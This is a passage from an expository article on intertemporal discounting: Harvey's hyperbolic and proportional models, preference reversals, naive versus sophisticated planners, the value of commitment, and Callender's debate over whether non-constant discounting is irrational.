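Setting s = 1 gives g(t) = a(t), so g and a are the same function. Now compare period s with period st, which is t times as far along. The ratio of the two period numbers is t, so a(st)/a(s) = a(t), or

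a(st) = a(s)·a(t).

The powers a(t) = 1/t^r satisfy this equation. They are the only solutions if the weights never rise with time, because the weight on period 2 then determines all the others. For example, if a(2) is 1/2, then a(3)^12 must lie between (1/2)^20 and (1/2)^19, because 3^12 lies between 2^19 and 2^20. This puts a(3) between 0.315 and 0.334, and higher powers of 3 narrow the range toward 1/3. The same argument works for every period and every value of a(2). If the planner discounts at all, r is above 0.

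A single answer from the planner therefore determines the whole curve. If a(10) is 1/2, then r is about 0.30. The discount rate between period t and the next is (1 + 1/t)^r − 1, which is roughly r/t. With r = 1, the rate is 100 per cent between periods 1 and 2, 10 per cent between periods 10 and 11, and 1 per cent between periods 100 and 101.

Ahlbrecht and Weber (1995), in *Hyperbolic Discounting Models in Prescriptive Theory of Intertemporal Choice*, credit Harvey with providing the axioms for hyperbolic discounting. They suggest thinking of every discounter as applying a constant rate to perceived time. Perceived time equals clock time for an exponential discounter, but for Harvey's planner it grows with the logarithm of clock time, so periods 10 and 20 seem as far apart as periods 100 and 200.

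Bleichrodt, Keskin and colleagues (2015), in *Discounted Utility and Present Value*, offer a test that is easier to put to people than a condition on ratios. The test is to ask someone what they would give up now for an extra payment later. If the answer depends only on the size and date of the payment, and not on the person's other income, then the person values money in proportion to its amount and may have discount weights of any shape. For the discount rate to be constant, the answer must also stay the same when both the sacrifice and the payment are delayed by one period. Harvey's planner with r = 1 fails this second condition, giving up 1/2 in period 1 for one unit in period 2, but 2/3 in period 2 for one unit in period 3.

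### Proportional discounting

The weight 1/t^r is undefined at t = 0, so the present has to be period 1, and the length of a period affects the results. With r = 1, an outcome a year away has a weight of 1/2 if the planner counts in years, 1/13 in months and 1/366 in days. Doyle (2013), in *Survey of time preference, delay discounting models*, describes the usual fix, adding a small constant to every delay. The constant might be an hour in an experiment, since a participant offered money "now" expects to receive it at the end of the session, but there is no obvious choice for a public project.

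Harvey's later article, *Proportional Discounting of Future Costs and Benefits* (1995), proposes a family of weights in which this constant is the parameter that the planner chooses. It begins with a model that allows any weights, then adds a condition on social preferences that leaves only linear fractional ones, meaning one linear function of time divided by another. If the present has a weight of 1 and the weights shrink towards zero, they take the familiar hyperbolic form

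D(t) = 1/(1 + kt) = b/(b + t), with b = 1/k,

where t is again the delay from the present. These weights are equivalent to requiring that the compensation for waiting grow in proportion to the delay. A planner who wants 3.4 per cent more for waiting one year wants 34 per cent more for ten years and 340 per cent more for a hundred. This is simple interest, whereas a constant discount rate is compound interest.

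The second form of the formula shows how it relates to the 1986 condition. Trade-offs depend on the ratio of b + t to b + s, so the planner has relative timing preferences with r = 1 when time is counted from b years before the present. The weight falls to one half at a delay of b years.

The table compares both families with a constant rate of 3 per cent. For relative timing preferences, the periods are years, so an outcome ten years away falls in period 11. The last two rows use parameters that match the constant rate at ten years.

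| Weights | 10 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, 3 per cent | 0.744 | 0.052 | 0.0000004 |
| Relative timing, r = 1 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Relative timing, r = 0.123 | 0.744 | 0.566 | 0.465 |
| Proportional, k = 0.0344 | 0.744 | 0.225 | 0.055 |

For any r, the weight 1/t^r eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve, which is why Harvey says the model gives the distant future more importance. That effect may take a long time to appear. With r = 1, the planner gives every outcome in the next 175 years or so less weight than the 3 per cent planner does. The two families also differ greatly. Planners who agree about the next ten years can give the year 500 a weight of 0.465 or 0.055, depending on which condition they accept.

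Weights that fall this slowly have an infinite total if the future has no end. With weights of 1/t, the years from 1,001 to 2,000 have a combined weight of about 0.69, as do the years from 2,001 to 4,000 and every later doubling. Jamison and Jamison, in *Characterizing the Amount and Speed of Discounting Procedures*, point out that for a planner with weights of 1/(1 + kt), any improvement that ends at some date, however large or long-lasting, counts for less than a tiny loss that begins afterwards and never stops. The total is finite only if the denominator has an exponent above 1. They suggest 1/(1 + kt)², which has the same total as a constant rate of k. With k = 0.03, it gives a weight of 0.063 at 100 years and 0.004 at 500.

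In the 1986 papers, Harvey avoided infinite totals by ranking only plans whose weighted sum is finite. Harvey and Østerdal (2005), in *Preferences Between Continuous Streams of Events*, keep this restriction to allow what they call slow discounting in studies of natural resources or public health. The models in Harvey and Østerdal (2011), *Discounting Models for Outcomes over Continuous Time*, include plans that deliver the same outcome for ever, so for an unlimited future the weights must have a finite total, which rules out 1/(1 + kt). A planner who sets a last date doesn't have to choose between these approaches.

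### The years 2050 and 2051

Suppose that in 2026 a government adopts relative timing preferences with r = 1 and makes 2026 period 1. Then 2050 is period 25 and 2051 is period 26, so 2051 counts 25/26 (about 96 per cent) as much as 2050. If the government of 2050 applies the same rule with 2050 as period 1, then 2051 is period 2 and counts half as much as 2050.

A project that costs 1 in 2050 and returns 1.5 in 2051 has a value of −1/25 + 1.5/26 = 0.018 in 2026, so the government approves it. In 2050 its value is −1 + 1.5/2 = −0.25, so the government rejects it. If the government repeats the calculation every year, it will approve the project through 2048 and be indifferent in 2049. It will also approve in 2026 and reject in 2050 any project with the same cost and dates that returns between 1.04 and 2.

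Harvey noticed this in 1986, using the same pair of years. With a constant rate, he wrote, the trade-off between 2050 and 2051 is the same whether the model represents the preferences of current society or of society in 2050. With relative timing preferences, current society is closer to indifference between the two years than society in 2050 will be. Harvey listed this among the issues the model leaves out, along with other changes in social preferences over time, and didn't treat it as an error. The preferences of a future society enter the model only to the extent that people today care about them.

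Harvey's condition leads to this reversal only if the government restarts the numbering. If it keeps the weights it chose in 2026, the project's value in 2050 is still 0.018, and the project goes ahead.

A planner who restarts the numbering each year and applies relative timing preferences afresh violates Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency if they discount the future at all. When 2050 is period p, the weight on 2051 relative to 2050 is (p/(p + 1))^r, which changes as p falls from 25 to 1 unless r is 0. Discounting under Harvey's condition isn't stationary, so by Halevy's result the planner can keep either time invariance or time consistency but not both.

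Ahlbrecht and Weber add that the reversal matters only if someone will reconsider the decision and is free to change it. They give mergers, new factories and hiring as examples of decisions that bind a company. If the government of 2026 can sign a contract that its successors can't cancel, it can use Harvey's weights without risk to the project. This is one of several arguments for non-constant discounting, which Harvey defended in 1994.

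### Decreasing impatience and dominated choices

A restarted hyperbola and a restarted 1/t^r both cause reversals, but it isn't obvious which causes more. Prelec (2004), in *Decreasing Impatience*, proposes a way to compare them. Suppose someone is indifferent between a smaller reward and a larger, later one. They have decreasing impatience if adding the same delay to both never makes them prefer the smaller one. This holds exactly when the logarithm of the discount weight, plotted against delay, is convex, falling less and less steeply. For exponential weights the logarithm is a straight line. For 1/(1 + t)^r it is −r·ln(1 + t), which is convex.

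Prelec ties this measure to a mistake that no constant-rate discounter would make, which is to end up with a reward when the same reward was available sooner. Take a planner who restarts the weights 1/(1 + t) at every decision, with t in years. In year 10 the planner will choose between 100 at once and 150 in year 11. Seen from year 0, these are worth 100/11 = 9.1 and 150/12 = 12.5, so the planner wants to wait for the 150. In year 10 they are worth 100 and 75, so the planner will take the 100. What happens in year 0 depends on whether the planner foresees this:

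- A naive planner, who expects to wait, turns down an offer of 100 in year 8, worth 11.1, because 150 in year 11 is worth more. In year 10 the planner takes the 100 after all and so receives the same amount two years later than necessary.
- A sophisticated planner, who foresees the change of mind, expects to end up with 100 in year 10, worth 9.1. The planner therefore accepts a binding offer of 150 in year 12, worth 11.5, although waiting in year 10 would have brought the same 150 a year sooner.

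Prelec's theorem covers all two-stage problems of this kind. One set of weights can lead to such choices, for some sizes of reward, at every combination of dates where another set can, if and only if its logarithm is more convex. The result holds for both naive and sophisticated agents. It depends on the agent restarting the clock, and Prelec describes the inconsistent person as someone who "resets the zero on the discount function" at the next decision. A planner who keeps the year-0 weights turns down the 100 in year 8 and receives 150 in year 11.

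Raising every weight to the same power doesn't change the degree of decreasing impatience, so Harvey's parameter r controls how much the planner discounts without affecting that degree. A planner with r = 0.123 discounts far less than one with r = 1. Both are vulnerable to dominated choices at the same dates, though with different rewards. In proportional discounting, however, k controls both the amount of discounting and the degree of decreasing impatience.

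Suppose that the two planners in the table who agree with the 3 per cent rate at ten years both restart their clocks, and that each must choose between a payment in year 10 and a larger one in year 11. The relative timing planner wants at least 1.1 per cent extra to wait when asked in year 0, and 8.9 per cent when asked in year 10. The proportional planner wants 2.6 per cent and then 3.4 per cent. Each planner will plan to wait and then break the plan if the extra payment falls between its two figures, and this range is about ten times as wide for the relative timing planner. A government that wants to give the distant future more weight but expects its successors to restart the clock would therefore keep more of its plans with proportional discounting, though it would give the year 500 much less weight than with relative timing discounting.

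### When tastes change as well

The officials who apply a government's discount rates change over time, and so do their views about what is worth having. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, asks what principle would justify keeping the same schedule of rates despite these changes. In Webb's model, the decision maker at date a values outcomes by a utility function u_a, which may change between dates, but always discounts by the same function of delay. The decision maker doesn't anticipate later changes of taste and applies current tastes to the whole future.

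Webb separates discounting from taste by comparing intervals of time. The decision maker considers replacing a baseline outcome with one that is better by current standards, during either of two intervals. If the two improvements are equally attractive, the intervals have equal weight, whatever the outcomes were. Webb also covers cases in which the plans differ outside the intervals. Webb's function D gives the weight of everything from a given delay onwards, so the weight of an interval is the amount by which D falls across it.

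Webb then states two conditions, which resemble time invariance and time consistency but apply only to these weights:

- **Time tradeoff invariance**: if two intervals have equal weight now, they still have equal weight when the intervals and the decision date all move by the same amount.
- **Time tradeoff consistency**: if two intervals have equal weight now, they still have equal weight when only the decision date moves.

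For example, let D(t) = 1/(1 + t), with t in years. At date 0, the interval from year 1 to year 2 has weight 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and the interval from year 2 to year 5 has the same weight, 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6. At date 1, the intervals from year 2 to year 3 and from year 3 to year 6 have equal weight by the same calculation, as invariance requires. But the original intervals now have weights 1/2 and 3/10, so time tradeoff consistency fails.

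Webb proves that, given some basic conditions on preferences, time tradeoff invariance holds exactly when the decision maker always applies the same discount weight to the same delay, however much their tastes change. If time tradeoff consistency also holds, the discount rate must be constant. Halevy's time invariance is stronger than Webb's condition, because in this model it also requires tastes to stay the same.

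Webb reports that the United States recommends a constant rate of 2 per cent a year for evaluating public projects, which satisfies both conditions. The United Kingdom uses 3.5 per cent for delays of up to 30 years, 3 per cent for delays of 31 to 75 years and 2.5 per cent beyond that, which violates time tradeoff consistency when each new evaluation restarts the schedule. Suppose each rate applies to the years within its band, and a project costs 1 in 80 years and returns 1.032 a year later. British officials would approve it now, at 2.5 per cent, but reject it once both dates were within 30 years, at 3.5 per cent. The same reversal occurs in Harvey's example, but there it affects returns between 4 and 100 per cent for the project in 2050, while the British schedule can cause it only for one-year returns between 2.5 and 3.5 per cent.

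In Webb's model, a constant rate doesn't guarantee that a government will keep its plans, because tastes can still change. If the officials of 2026 plan a dam for 2050 and their successors would rather keep the valley, the successors will cancel the dam even though both use a rate of 2 per cent. A lower rate or a different discount curve wouldn't change their minds if they think that, in every year, the valley is better without a dam.

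## How plans are revised when consistency fails

The naive and sophisticated planners in Prelec's example had the same weights but made different mistakes, because only one of them foresaw the change of mind. A third kind of agent can prevent the change. Strotz described all three in 1955, and economists now define them as follows:

- A **naive agent** wrongly expects to keep its plan. It picks the best plan by its current weights, takes the first step, and then plans again with weights that have shifted.
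- A **sophisticated agent** foresees its later changes of mind and picks the best plan among those it will actually carry out.
- A **committed agent** can bind itself to the plan it prefers at the start.

Strotz called people of the first kind "spendthrifts" and quoted the *Odyssey* to introduce the third kind. In the passage, Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up and tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Robert Pollak refined these ideas in 1968. In his definition, which Drouhin quotes, a naive agent believes at every decision that it could bind its future behaviour. A naive agent and a committed one with the same weights therefore take the same first step and differ only afterwards.

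### Dividing 120 units over three periods

Suppose an agent has 120 units to consume over three periods. Consuming c units in a period has a value of ln c, so each doubling adds the same amount of value. The agent is quasi-hyperbolic with β = 0.5 and doesn't otherwise discount, so it always gives the present a weight of 1 and every later period a weight of 0.5. With logarithmic utility, the best plan divides the units in proportion to these weights.

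In period 1 the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the best plan is to consume 60, 30 and 30. The committed agent follows this plan.

The naive agent makes the same plan and consumes 60. In period 2 it has 60 units left, but its weights on the two remaining periods are now 1 and 0.5. It consumes 40 and leaves 20, although it had planned to consume 30 and leave 30.

To find what the sophisticated agent does, economists treat it as a series of selves, one for each period, each of which controls only its own period's consumption. They then use backward induction, which means solving the last self's problem first and working back to the present. The third self consumes whatever it receives. The second self keeps two-thirds of what it receives and passes on one-third. The first self can't change that division, so it can only decide how much to pass on. If it consumes c, its plan is worth

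ln c + 0.5·ln(⅔(120 − c)) + 0.5·ln(⅓(120 − c)).

The fractions ⅔ and ⅓ only add a constant, so the first self maximises ln c + ln(120 − c) and consumes 60. The sophisticated agent therefore consumes 60, 40 and 20, as the naive one does. But it expected this from the start, so it never revises its plan.

Game theorists call this kind of solution a subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), a university lecture, explains that the naive agent's behaviour needs a different definition because the agent is wrong about what its later selves will do.

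Strotz gave another solution for an agent that reconsiders continuously. He claimed that it would behave like an exponential discounter whose constant rate equals the agent's own discount rate for the immediate future. Pollak corrected this mistake, which arose because Strotz had let each self rearrange consumption within its own brief moment but not change how much it left for later. In the same year, Pollak and Edmund Phelps introduced quasi-hyperbolic weights in a model of saving by successive generations. In the 1990s, David Laibson applied these weights to individual people, whom he assumed to be sophisticated.

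### Who saves more

Foresight makes no difference to saving in this example because it has two effects that cancel out under logarithmic utility. The second self divides the savings badly, judged by the first self's weights. Getting 40 and 20 is only as good as getting 28.3 in each period, so the bad division does as much harm as losing 5.7 per cent of the savings. The sophisticated agent expects this loss and the naive agent doesn't. Expecting it is a reason to save less, because each unit saved does less good, but also a reason to save more, because the agent will be worse off later.

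Pollak proved that the naive and sophisticated agents save the same amount under logarithmic utility, whatever their discount weights. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?*, extend this result to utility functions of the form

u(c) = c^(1−θ)/(1 − θ),

where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption rises, and θ = 1 stands for the logarithm. They prove that if the agent's preferences are inconsistent, the sophisticated agent saves a larger share of its wealth than the naive one when θ is above 1, and a smaller share when θ is below 1. The only exceptions are the last two periods, when both save the same share. The table applies their formulas to the 120 units, again with β = 0.5.

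| θ | Committed | Naive | Sophisticated | Harm from the bad division, as a share of savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80, 20, 20 | 80, 32, 8 | 82.8, 29.8, 7.4 | 10% |
| 1 | 60, 30, 30 | 60, 40, 20 | 60, 40, 20 | 5.7% |
| 2 | 49.7, 35.1, 35.1 | 49.7, 41.2, 29.1 | 49.3, 41.4, 29.3 | 2.9% |

Making present-biased people aware of their bias doesn't always lead them to save more. Groneck and colleagues point out that expecting it to would make sense if today's self were correcting for naive later selves, but a sophisticated agent's later selves are sophisticated too. The direction of the bias doesn't matter either, since an agent with β above 1, which puts too little weight on the present, also saves more when sophisticated if θ is above 1. The result depends on agents consuming a share of their wealth that doesn't vary with how much they have. It breaks down if wages are uncertain or the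 agent can't borrow, because the amount one self passes on can then change how the next self behaves.

Backward induction also needs a last period to start from. Karp (2007), in *Non-constant discounting in continuous time*, studies an endless sequence of planners who manage a resource such as a fishery, each in control for only a moment. A planner's best choice depends on how its successors would respond if it left them more or less than they expected. The equilibrium conditions don't determine that response, so a range of outcomes is possible.

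Suppose the planners' discount weights are the average of two exponential curves, with rates of 2 and 10 per cent a year. A committed planner would build up the stock until one more unit yielded 2 per cent a year. By Karp's formulas, planners who can't bind their successors may end up with any stock at which one more unit yields between 3.3 and 6 per cent. All of these stocks are smaller than the committed planner's. Once the stock has settled, the current planner and all later ones would gain if they all followed a rule of conserving slightly more, but none of them can impose it on the others.

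### Skipping a film and choosing a film

Many plans concern when to do something once. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares how three agents make this choice: a consistent agent with β = 1, a naive one with β = 0.5 and a sophisticated one with β = 0.5. The agents do not otherwise discount the future.

In the first example, someone goes to the cinema every Saturday but must skip one of the next four films to write a report. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order, and the person gives up the value of whichever film they skip. The benefit of the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday they write it.

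The consistent person writes the report on the first Saturday, at a cost of 3. On that day, the naive person compares a cost of 3 now with 5 next week, which counts as 2.5, and decides to wait. On the second Saturday, the naive person compares 5 now with 8 next week, which counts as 4, and on the third, 8 now with 13 next week, which counts as 6.5. The naive person waits each time and misses the best film, at a cost of 13.

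The sophisticated person works backwards. On the third Saturday they would wait, because losing 13 a week later counts as only 6.5. Waiting on the second Saturday would therefore mean losing 13 two weeks later, which also counts as 6.5, so they would write the report then and lose only 5. Knowing this, they can safely watch the first film and write the report a week later.

In the second example, the person has a coupon for one of the same four films and can't afford to see any others. The consistent person waits for the best film. The naive person plans to do the same, but uses the coupon on the third Saturday because they prefer 8 now to 13 next week, which counts as 6.5. The sophisticated person foresees this. On the second Saturday they would compare 5 now with 8 next week, which counts as 4, and would use the coupon. On the first Saturday they therefore compare 3 now with 5 next week,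 which counts as 2.5, and go to the worst film.

| | Consistent | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the report | Saturday 1, cost 3 | Saturday 4, cost 13 | Saturday 2, cost 5 |
| Using the coupon | Saturday 4, value 13 | Saturday 3, value 8 | Saturday 1, value 3 |

Foresight makes the person act earlier in both examples, because someone who expects to behave badly later has less to gain by waiting. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive one in problems of this kind. Acting earlier helps when the temptation is to put off a cost, as with the report, but does harm when the temptation is to take a reward too soon, as with the coupon.

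Even a slight bias can do a lot of damage in this way. Suppose β is 0.95 and an agent must do a task in one of the next 52 weeks, while its cost rises by 5 per cent a week. Each week, the naive agent counts next week's cost as 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975 of this week's, so it waits. It does the task in week 52, at twelve times the original cost. The sophisticated agent does the task in week 2, because it knows that if it waited then, it would not do the task until week 4, when the cost would be higher even after discounting.

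If the agents instead face a reward that grows by 5 per cent a week, the sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the reward in week 51 rather than wait for week 52. It would therefore take the reward in week 50, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier week, so it takes the reward in week 1. The naive agent waits until week 51 and gets more than eleven times as much. O'Donoghue and Rabin show more generally that, when no single cost or reward is very large, a small bias can cause large losses only for naive agents facing immediate costs and sophisticated agents facing immediate rewards. They measure losses by weighting every period equally.

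Sophisticated agents can even behave as if they were biased against the present. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a student can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and will miss the sports broadcast on the day they write. The paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written on either other day, and the broadcasts are worth 3, 8 and 13 respectively. A consistent student writes on Saturday. A sophisticated student with β = 0.5 knows that on Saturday they would put the paper off until Sunday, so they write a worse paper on Friday.

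The effect of foresight can also change when a person has more than one thing to do. Suppose a person can take a reward in two of three periods, and the rewards are 6, 11 and 21. With β = 0.5, the naive person takes the first reward, planning to take the third, but then takes the second instead. The sophisticated person skips the first reward, because with two rewards still to collect and two periods left, they will have to take both. They receive 32 in total, against the naive person's 17. If only one reward could be taken, the sophisticated person would take the 6.

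Naive agents may also waste effort on projects with several stages. *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) shows that such an agent may put effort into starting a project and then never finish it. This happens when the later stages take more effort than the earlier ones. The agent is willing to do the first stage because it expects to complete the rest.

O'Donoghue and Rabin see some merit in the idea that naive agents might learn from experience. But they also observe that people can know they are usually too optimistic about finishing projects and still be too optimistic about the current one.

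### What commitment is worth

In the 120-unit example, the first self prefers 60, 30 and 30 to 60, 40 and 20. It would give up about 3.5 of its 120 units to bind the second self to an equal division. Judged by its period-1 weights, a naive agent would benefit just as much from this commitment, but it would give up nothing for it because it expects to divide the savings equally anyway.

The commitment also has to be hard to escape, because in period 2 the agent would give up about 3.3 of its remaining 60 units to be free of it. Strotz regards such regret as normal, since a commitment is useful only if the agent would later want to break it.

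Agents may also be partly aware of their bias. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) uses a model in which effort e has an immediate cost of e²/2 and brings a reward of e one period later. A quasi-hyperbolic agent with no other discounting wants to exert effort 1 in every future period, but exerts only β when the time comes. A partially naive agent expects its future β to be higher than it really is.

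Partial awareness can make an agent greatly undervalue commitment. Suppose β is 0.5 but the agent believes its future β will be 0.8. Judged by its earlier preferences, an effort of e below 1 does harm of (1 − e)²/2. The agent expects this harm to be 0.02 per period, but it will be 0.125. The agent would accept a commitment that required no sacrifice, but it would give up less than a sixth of what the commitment is worth to get it.

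This may partly explain why people rarely pay for commitment. Laibson reports that many experiments have found people willing to restrict their own choices, but few willing to pay to do so. He adds that behavioural economists designed almost all of the commitment devices in these studies. He found few pure commitment devices on the market, among them software that blocks websites and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. More often, people join organisations that impose deadlines and progress reports. Laibson suggests that they may choose an employer by how well its workers have done, without predicting how they would behave under its rules.

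Strotz had a different explanation for why commitment isn't more common: people don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have. With the first self's 60 saved units, suppose that consumption in period 2 may turn out to be three times as valuable as usual, for example because of an illness. If it does, an agent without a commitment will consume 51 units and leave 9. The first self would think 51 too much, but would still prefer this split to 30 and 30. If the chance of such an emergency is above about 24 per cent, the first self is better off not committing, even when commitment costs nothing.

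Wanting commitment can also make people look patient. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) cite Laibson's 1997 work, in which sophisticated people choose to limit the money they will have available in the future. One way to do this is to ask for a payment to be delayed, whereas an observer who applied present bias directly to money would expect them to want it sooner.

### Revised plans that look consistent

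The naive agent with 120 units changes its plan, but its consumption alone doesn't show this. An agent with fixed weights of 1, ⅔ and ⅓ on the three periods would also consume 60, 40 and 20, and would have planned to do so from the beginning. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, call behaviour effectively consistent if the naive agent, the sophisticated agent and an agent with one fixed set of preferences would all consume the same amounts at all prices and incomes. The fixed weights here are neither exponential nor quasi-hyperbolic.

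Selden and Wei give two conditions, either of which is enough for effective consistency over three periods. The first is that preferences in both period 1 and period 2 have the form

f(g(c₁)·c₂, g(c₁)·c₃),

where f may change between the periods but g may not. Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts consumed. With such preferences, the agent's spending in period 1 doesn't depend on prices in later periods. The logarithmic agent is an example, since it always spends half its wealth in period 1, whatever later consumption will cost.

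The second condition is that the agent adds up separate values for the three periods, each extra unit consumed in period 3 is worth the same, and only the value of consumption in period 2 changes. The agent then chooses how much to consume in period 1 by weighing it against consumption in period 3, so a disagreement about period 2 doesn't affect that choice.

These conditions are quite special. Quasi-hyperbolic agents with θ = 0.5 or θ = 2 don't meet them, and their naive and sophisticated plans differ. Selden and Wei leave open whether other cases of effective consistency exist.

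An observer can still identify the naive agent by the arrangements it makes in advance. Suppose the agent saves by buying bonds that pay out in period 2 or period 3, and all prices are equal. In period 1 the naive agent buys 30 of each, and in period 2 it sells 10 of the later bonds to pay for extra consumption. The sophisticated agent buys 40 and 20 in period 1 and doesn't need to trade again. Asking both agents in period 1 what they intended to do would reveal the same difference.

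### Recognising a revision caused by discounting

When a record of the original plan exists, a revision caused by a falling discount rate or by present bias has three marks:

- The agent changes its mind as a reward or cost comes near.
- The change goes in a predictable direction, towards taking rewards sooner and putting off costs. An agent that planned to take a small early reward and then waits for a larger one has some other reason.
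- The agent has learned nothing new. Ainslie, in *"Eyes open" self-control*, includes this in the definition of impulsiveness, along with the requirement that the preference for the worse option is temporary.

Because the preference is temporary, it can be tested further. Suppose that on day 30 of the 110/100 example, someone offers to delay both payments by another 30 days. An agent that now prefers the 100 because of its delay-based weights will want the 110 again. An agent that has stopped trusting the payer, or has lost interest in the extra ten dollars, has no reason to switch back. Strotz's everyday example is a person who resolves to start saving next month and makes the same resolution when next month comes.

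Sophisticated agents don't show these signs, because they don't revise their plans. Their inconsistency appears in other ways, such as paying for commitment or writing the paper on Friday. O'Donoghue and Rabin also describe choices that no consistent agent would make, some of which identify naive agents too.

In one example, an agent must do a task in one of three periods. The task costs nothing and brings a reward of 1 in period 1, costs 5 and brings 8 in period 2, and costs 1 and brings nothing in period 3. Costs are immediate and rewards come later. A naive agent with β = 0.5 skips period 1 because it plans to do the task in period 2. But in period 2 the task is worth 4 − 5 = −1, against −0.5 for waiting, so the agent waits again and does the task in period 3, at a cost of 1 and with no reward. A consistent agent would never choose this outcome over a reward of 1 at no cost, even if its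 discount rate varied from period to period.

New information is the hardest thing to rule out, so Drouhin leaves uncertainty out of the model. Even without new information, some changes of mind are unrelated to discounting. In Shefrin's (2025) example, people plan which risks they will take, then change their minds as events unfold, even though the plan already covered those events.

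## Whether inconsistent discounting is irrational

Many early economists thought it irrational to care less about a pleasure merely because it was further off. William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1871 that a person with perfect foresight would discount the future only for its uncertainty. Most economists today accept any rate of discounting as a matter of taste but hold that a rational person's rate must be constant. Callender's *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* traces this newer standard to Strotz's theorem. Economists took the theorem to mean that only people who discount at a constant rate are sure to keep their plans, and reasoned that a trader could profit from anyone else.

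### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

Suppose an agent owns a claim to 100 dollars on day 30, and a trader owns a claim to 110 dollars on day 31. On day 0, the trader offers to swap claims for a fee of 50 cents. On day 30, the trader offers to swap back for another 50 cents. The table shows how four agents respond and how much each values the 110 and the 100 dollars.

| Agent | Day 0 | Day 30 | Result |
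|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2, delay-based weights, naive | swaps (15.3 against 14.3) | swaps back (91.7 against 100) | 100 on day 30, minus 1 dollar in fees |
| The same weights, sophisticated | refuses | keeps the 100 | 100 on day 30, no fees |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2, fixed-date weights | swaps (15.3 against 14.3) | refuses (15.3 against 14.3) | 110 on day 31, minus 50 cents |
| Exponential, δ falls from 0.99 to 0.90, naive | swaps (80.6 against 74.0) | swaps back (99 against 100) | 100 on day 30, minus 1 dollar in fees |

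The naive hyperbolic agent ends up with the claim it started with and is a dollar poorer. This is a bad result under any discount weights, because refusing both trades would have brought the same 100 dollars on the same day. The trader could have charged this agent up to 99 cents for the first swap and 8.33 dollars for the second.

The sophisticated agent refuses the first swap because it foresees that it would pay to reverse the trade. The agent with fixed-date weights pays one fee and gets the later payment, which it still wants on day 30. But the trader profits from the exponential agent whose rate changes, so this argument supports time consistency rather than any particular discount curve.

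Foresight doesn't protect an agent from every bad bargain. The sophisticated planner in a two-stage problem like Prelec's made no false prediction, but it still accepted a contract that paid 150 one year later than necessary. Whoever sold the contract would keep a year's interest.

### Losses without a trader

Callender doubts that being open to exploitation makes anyone irrational. To exploit an agent, a trader has to know that the agent will change its mind, and at what prices, and few people meet such a trader. A draft paper, *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, gives the example of someone who discounts by 5 per cent at every step except one, where the rate is 4.99 per cent. A trader could extract about a cent from this person for every hundred dollars at stake. It seems harsh to call the person irrational for that, especially if they have good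 reason to think they won't meet such a trader.

Philosophers have a similar dispute about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability. One response is that such a person should avoid betting with the bookmaker.

The best reply is that inconsistent agents can lose even when no trader exploits them. O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive film-goer put off writing a report until it meant missing a film worth 13 instead of one worth 3. That loss, like the fees in the table, came partly from a false belief about future behaviour, so one could attribute it to the forecast rather than the discount weights. But the sophisticated film-goer had no false beliefs and still used the coupon on the worst film. Disagreement between an agent's earlier and later selves can therefore harm the agent even when it foresees the disagreement.

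### Adding a premise about arbitrariness

Since the threat of exploitation supports only time consistency, an argument for exponential discounting needs something more. Callender reconstructs what he considers the best available argument, before rejecting it:

1. An outcome's position in time is not in itself a reason to value it more or less. Preferences should therefore not depend on the calendar date, which gives time invariance.
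2. An agent that violates time consistency can end up worse off by its own standards, as the naive agent did. Preferences should therefore be time consistent.
3. Time invariance and time consistency together imply stationarity.
4. Stationarity, with Fishburn and Rubinstein's other axioms, implies exponential discounting.

The last two steps are mathematics, so the dispute is about the first two. Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls, among others, support the first, but it may also rule out discounting at a constant positive rate. Rawls also rejected preferring a smaller present good to a greater future one simply because it is nearer. If position in time is never a reason to prefer one good to another, neither is delay, and the only rational discount rate is zero.

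Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, agrees with Callender that if any discounting is permissible, non-exponential discounting is too, but he thinks that no discounting for time is permissible. This position is coherent, and an agent that never discounts has all three properties. But the position doesn't help an economist defend a constant rate of 3 per cent, because that defence requires a reason to ignore dates while still caring about delays.

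Others think the first step is too demanding even when applied to dates. Someone choosing between opera tickets for this month and next, all else being equal, may just feel like going this month. That preference is arbitrary, but it seems permissible. Lowry and Peterson (2016), in *Pure Time Preference*, argue that two options of equal intrinsic value don't give anyone a reason to be indifferent between them, because the two values cancel out and leave the person free to prefer either.

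Callender himself objects that time can't be separated from what happens in it. People age and die, and their circumstances change. When he was young, he never filled the tank of his unreliable car because he didn't expect it to last. To test whether someone cares about time alone, one would have to move their whole life and surroundings to a later date. Callender thinks this would only rename the dates, so it is trivial that the person shouldn't care. If anything stays behind, the person may have a good reason to care.

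Greene replies that a preference is irrational if it rests even partly on a pure time preference, so there is no need to isolate one. The draft paper answers with the example of someone who skips a baseball game because the stadium is too far away. They would happily go if they could get there instantly, so their objection is to the traffic. It isn't clear that any part of their preference is about distance alone, and the same may be true of delay.

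### A derivation from temporal neutrality

In *Temporal neutrality implies exponential temporal discounting*, Callender gives a second derivation of exponential discounting, which doesn't depend on exploitation. It starts from temporal neutrality, the view that the timing of good and bad things in a life doesn't matter in itself. The tensed version, that it shouldn't matter where the present falls, implies time consistency, and the tenseless version, that calendar dates shouldn't matter, implies time invariance. Together they imply stationarity, and hence exponential discounting.

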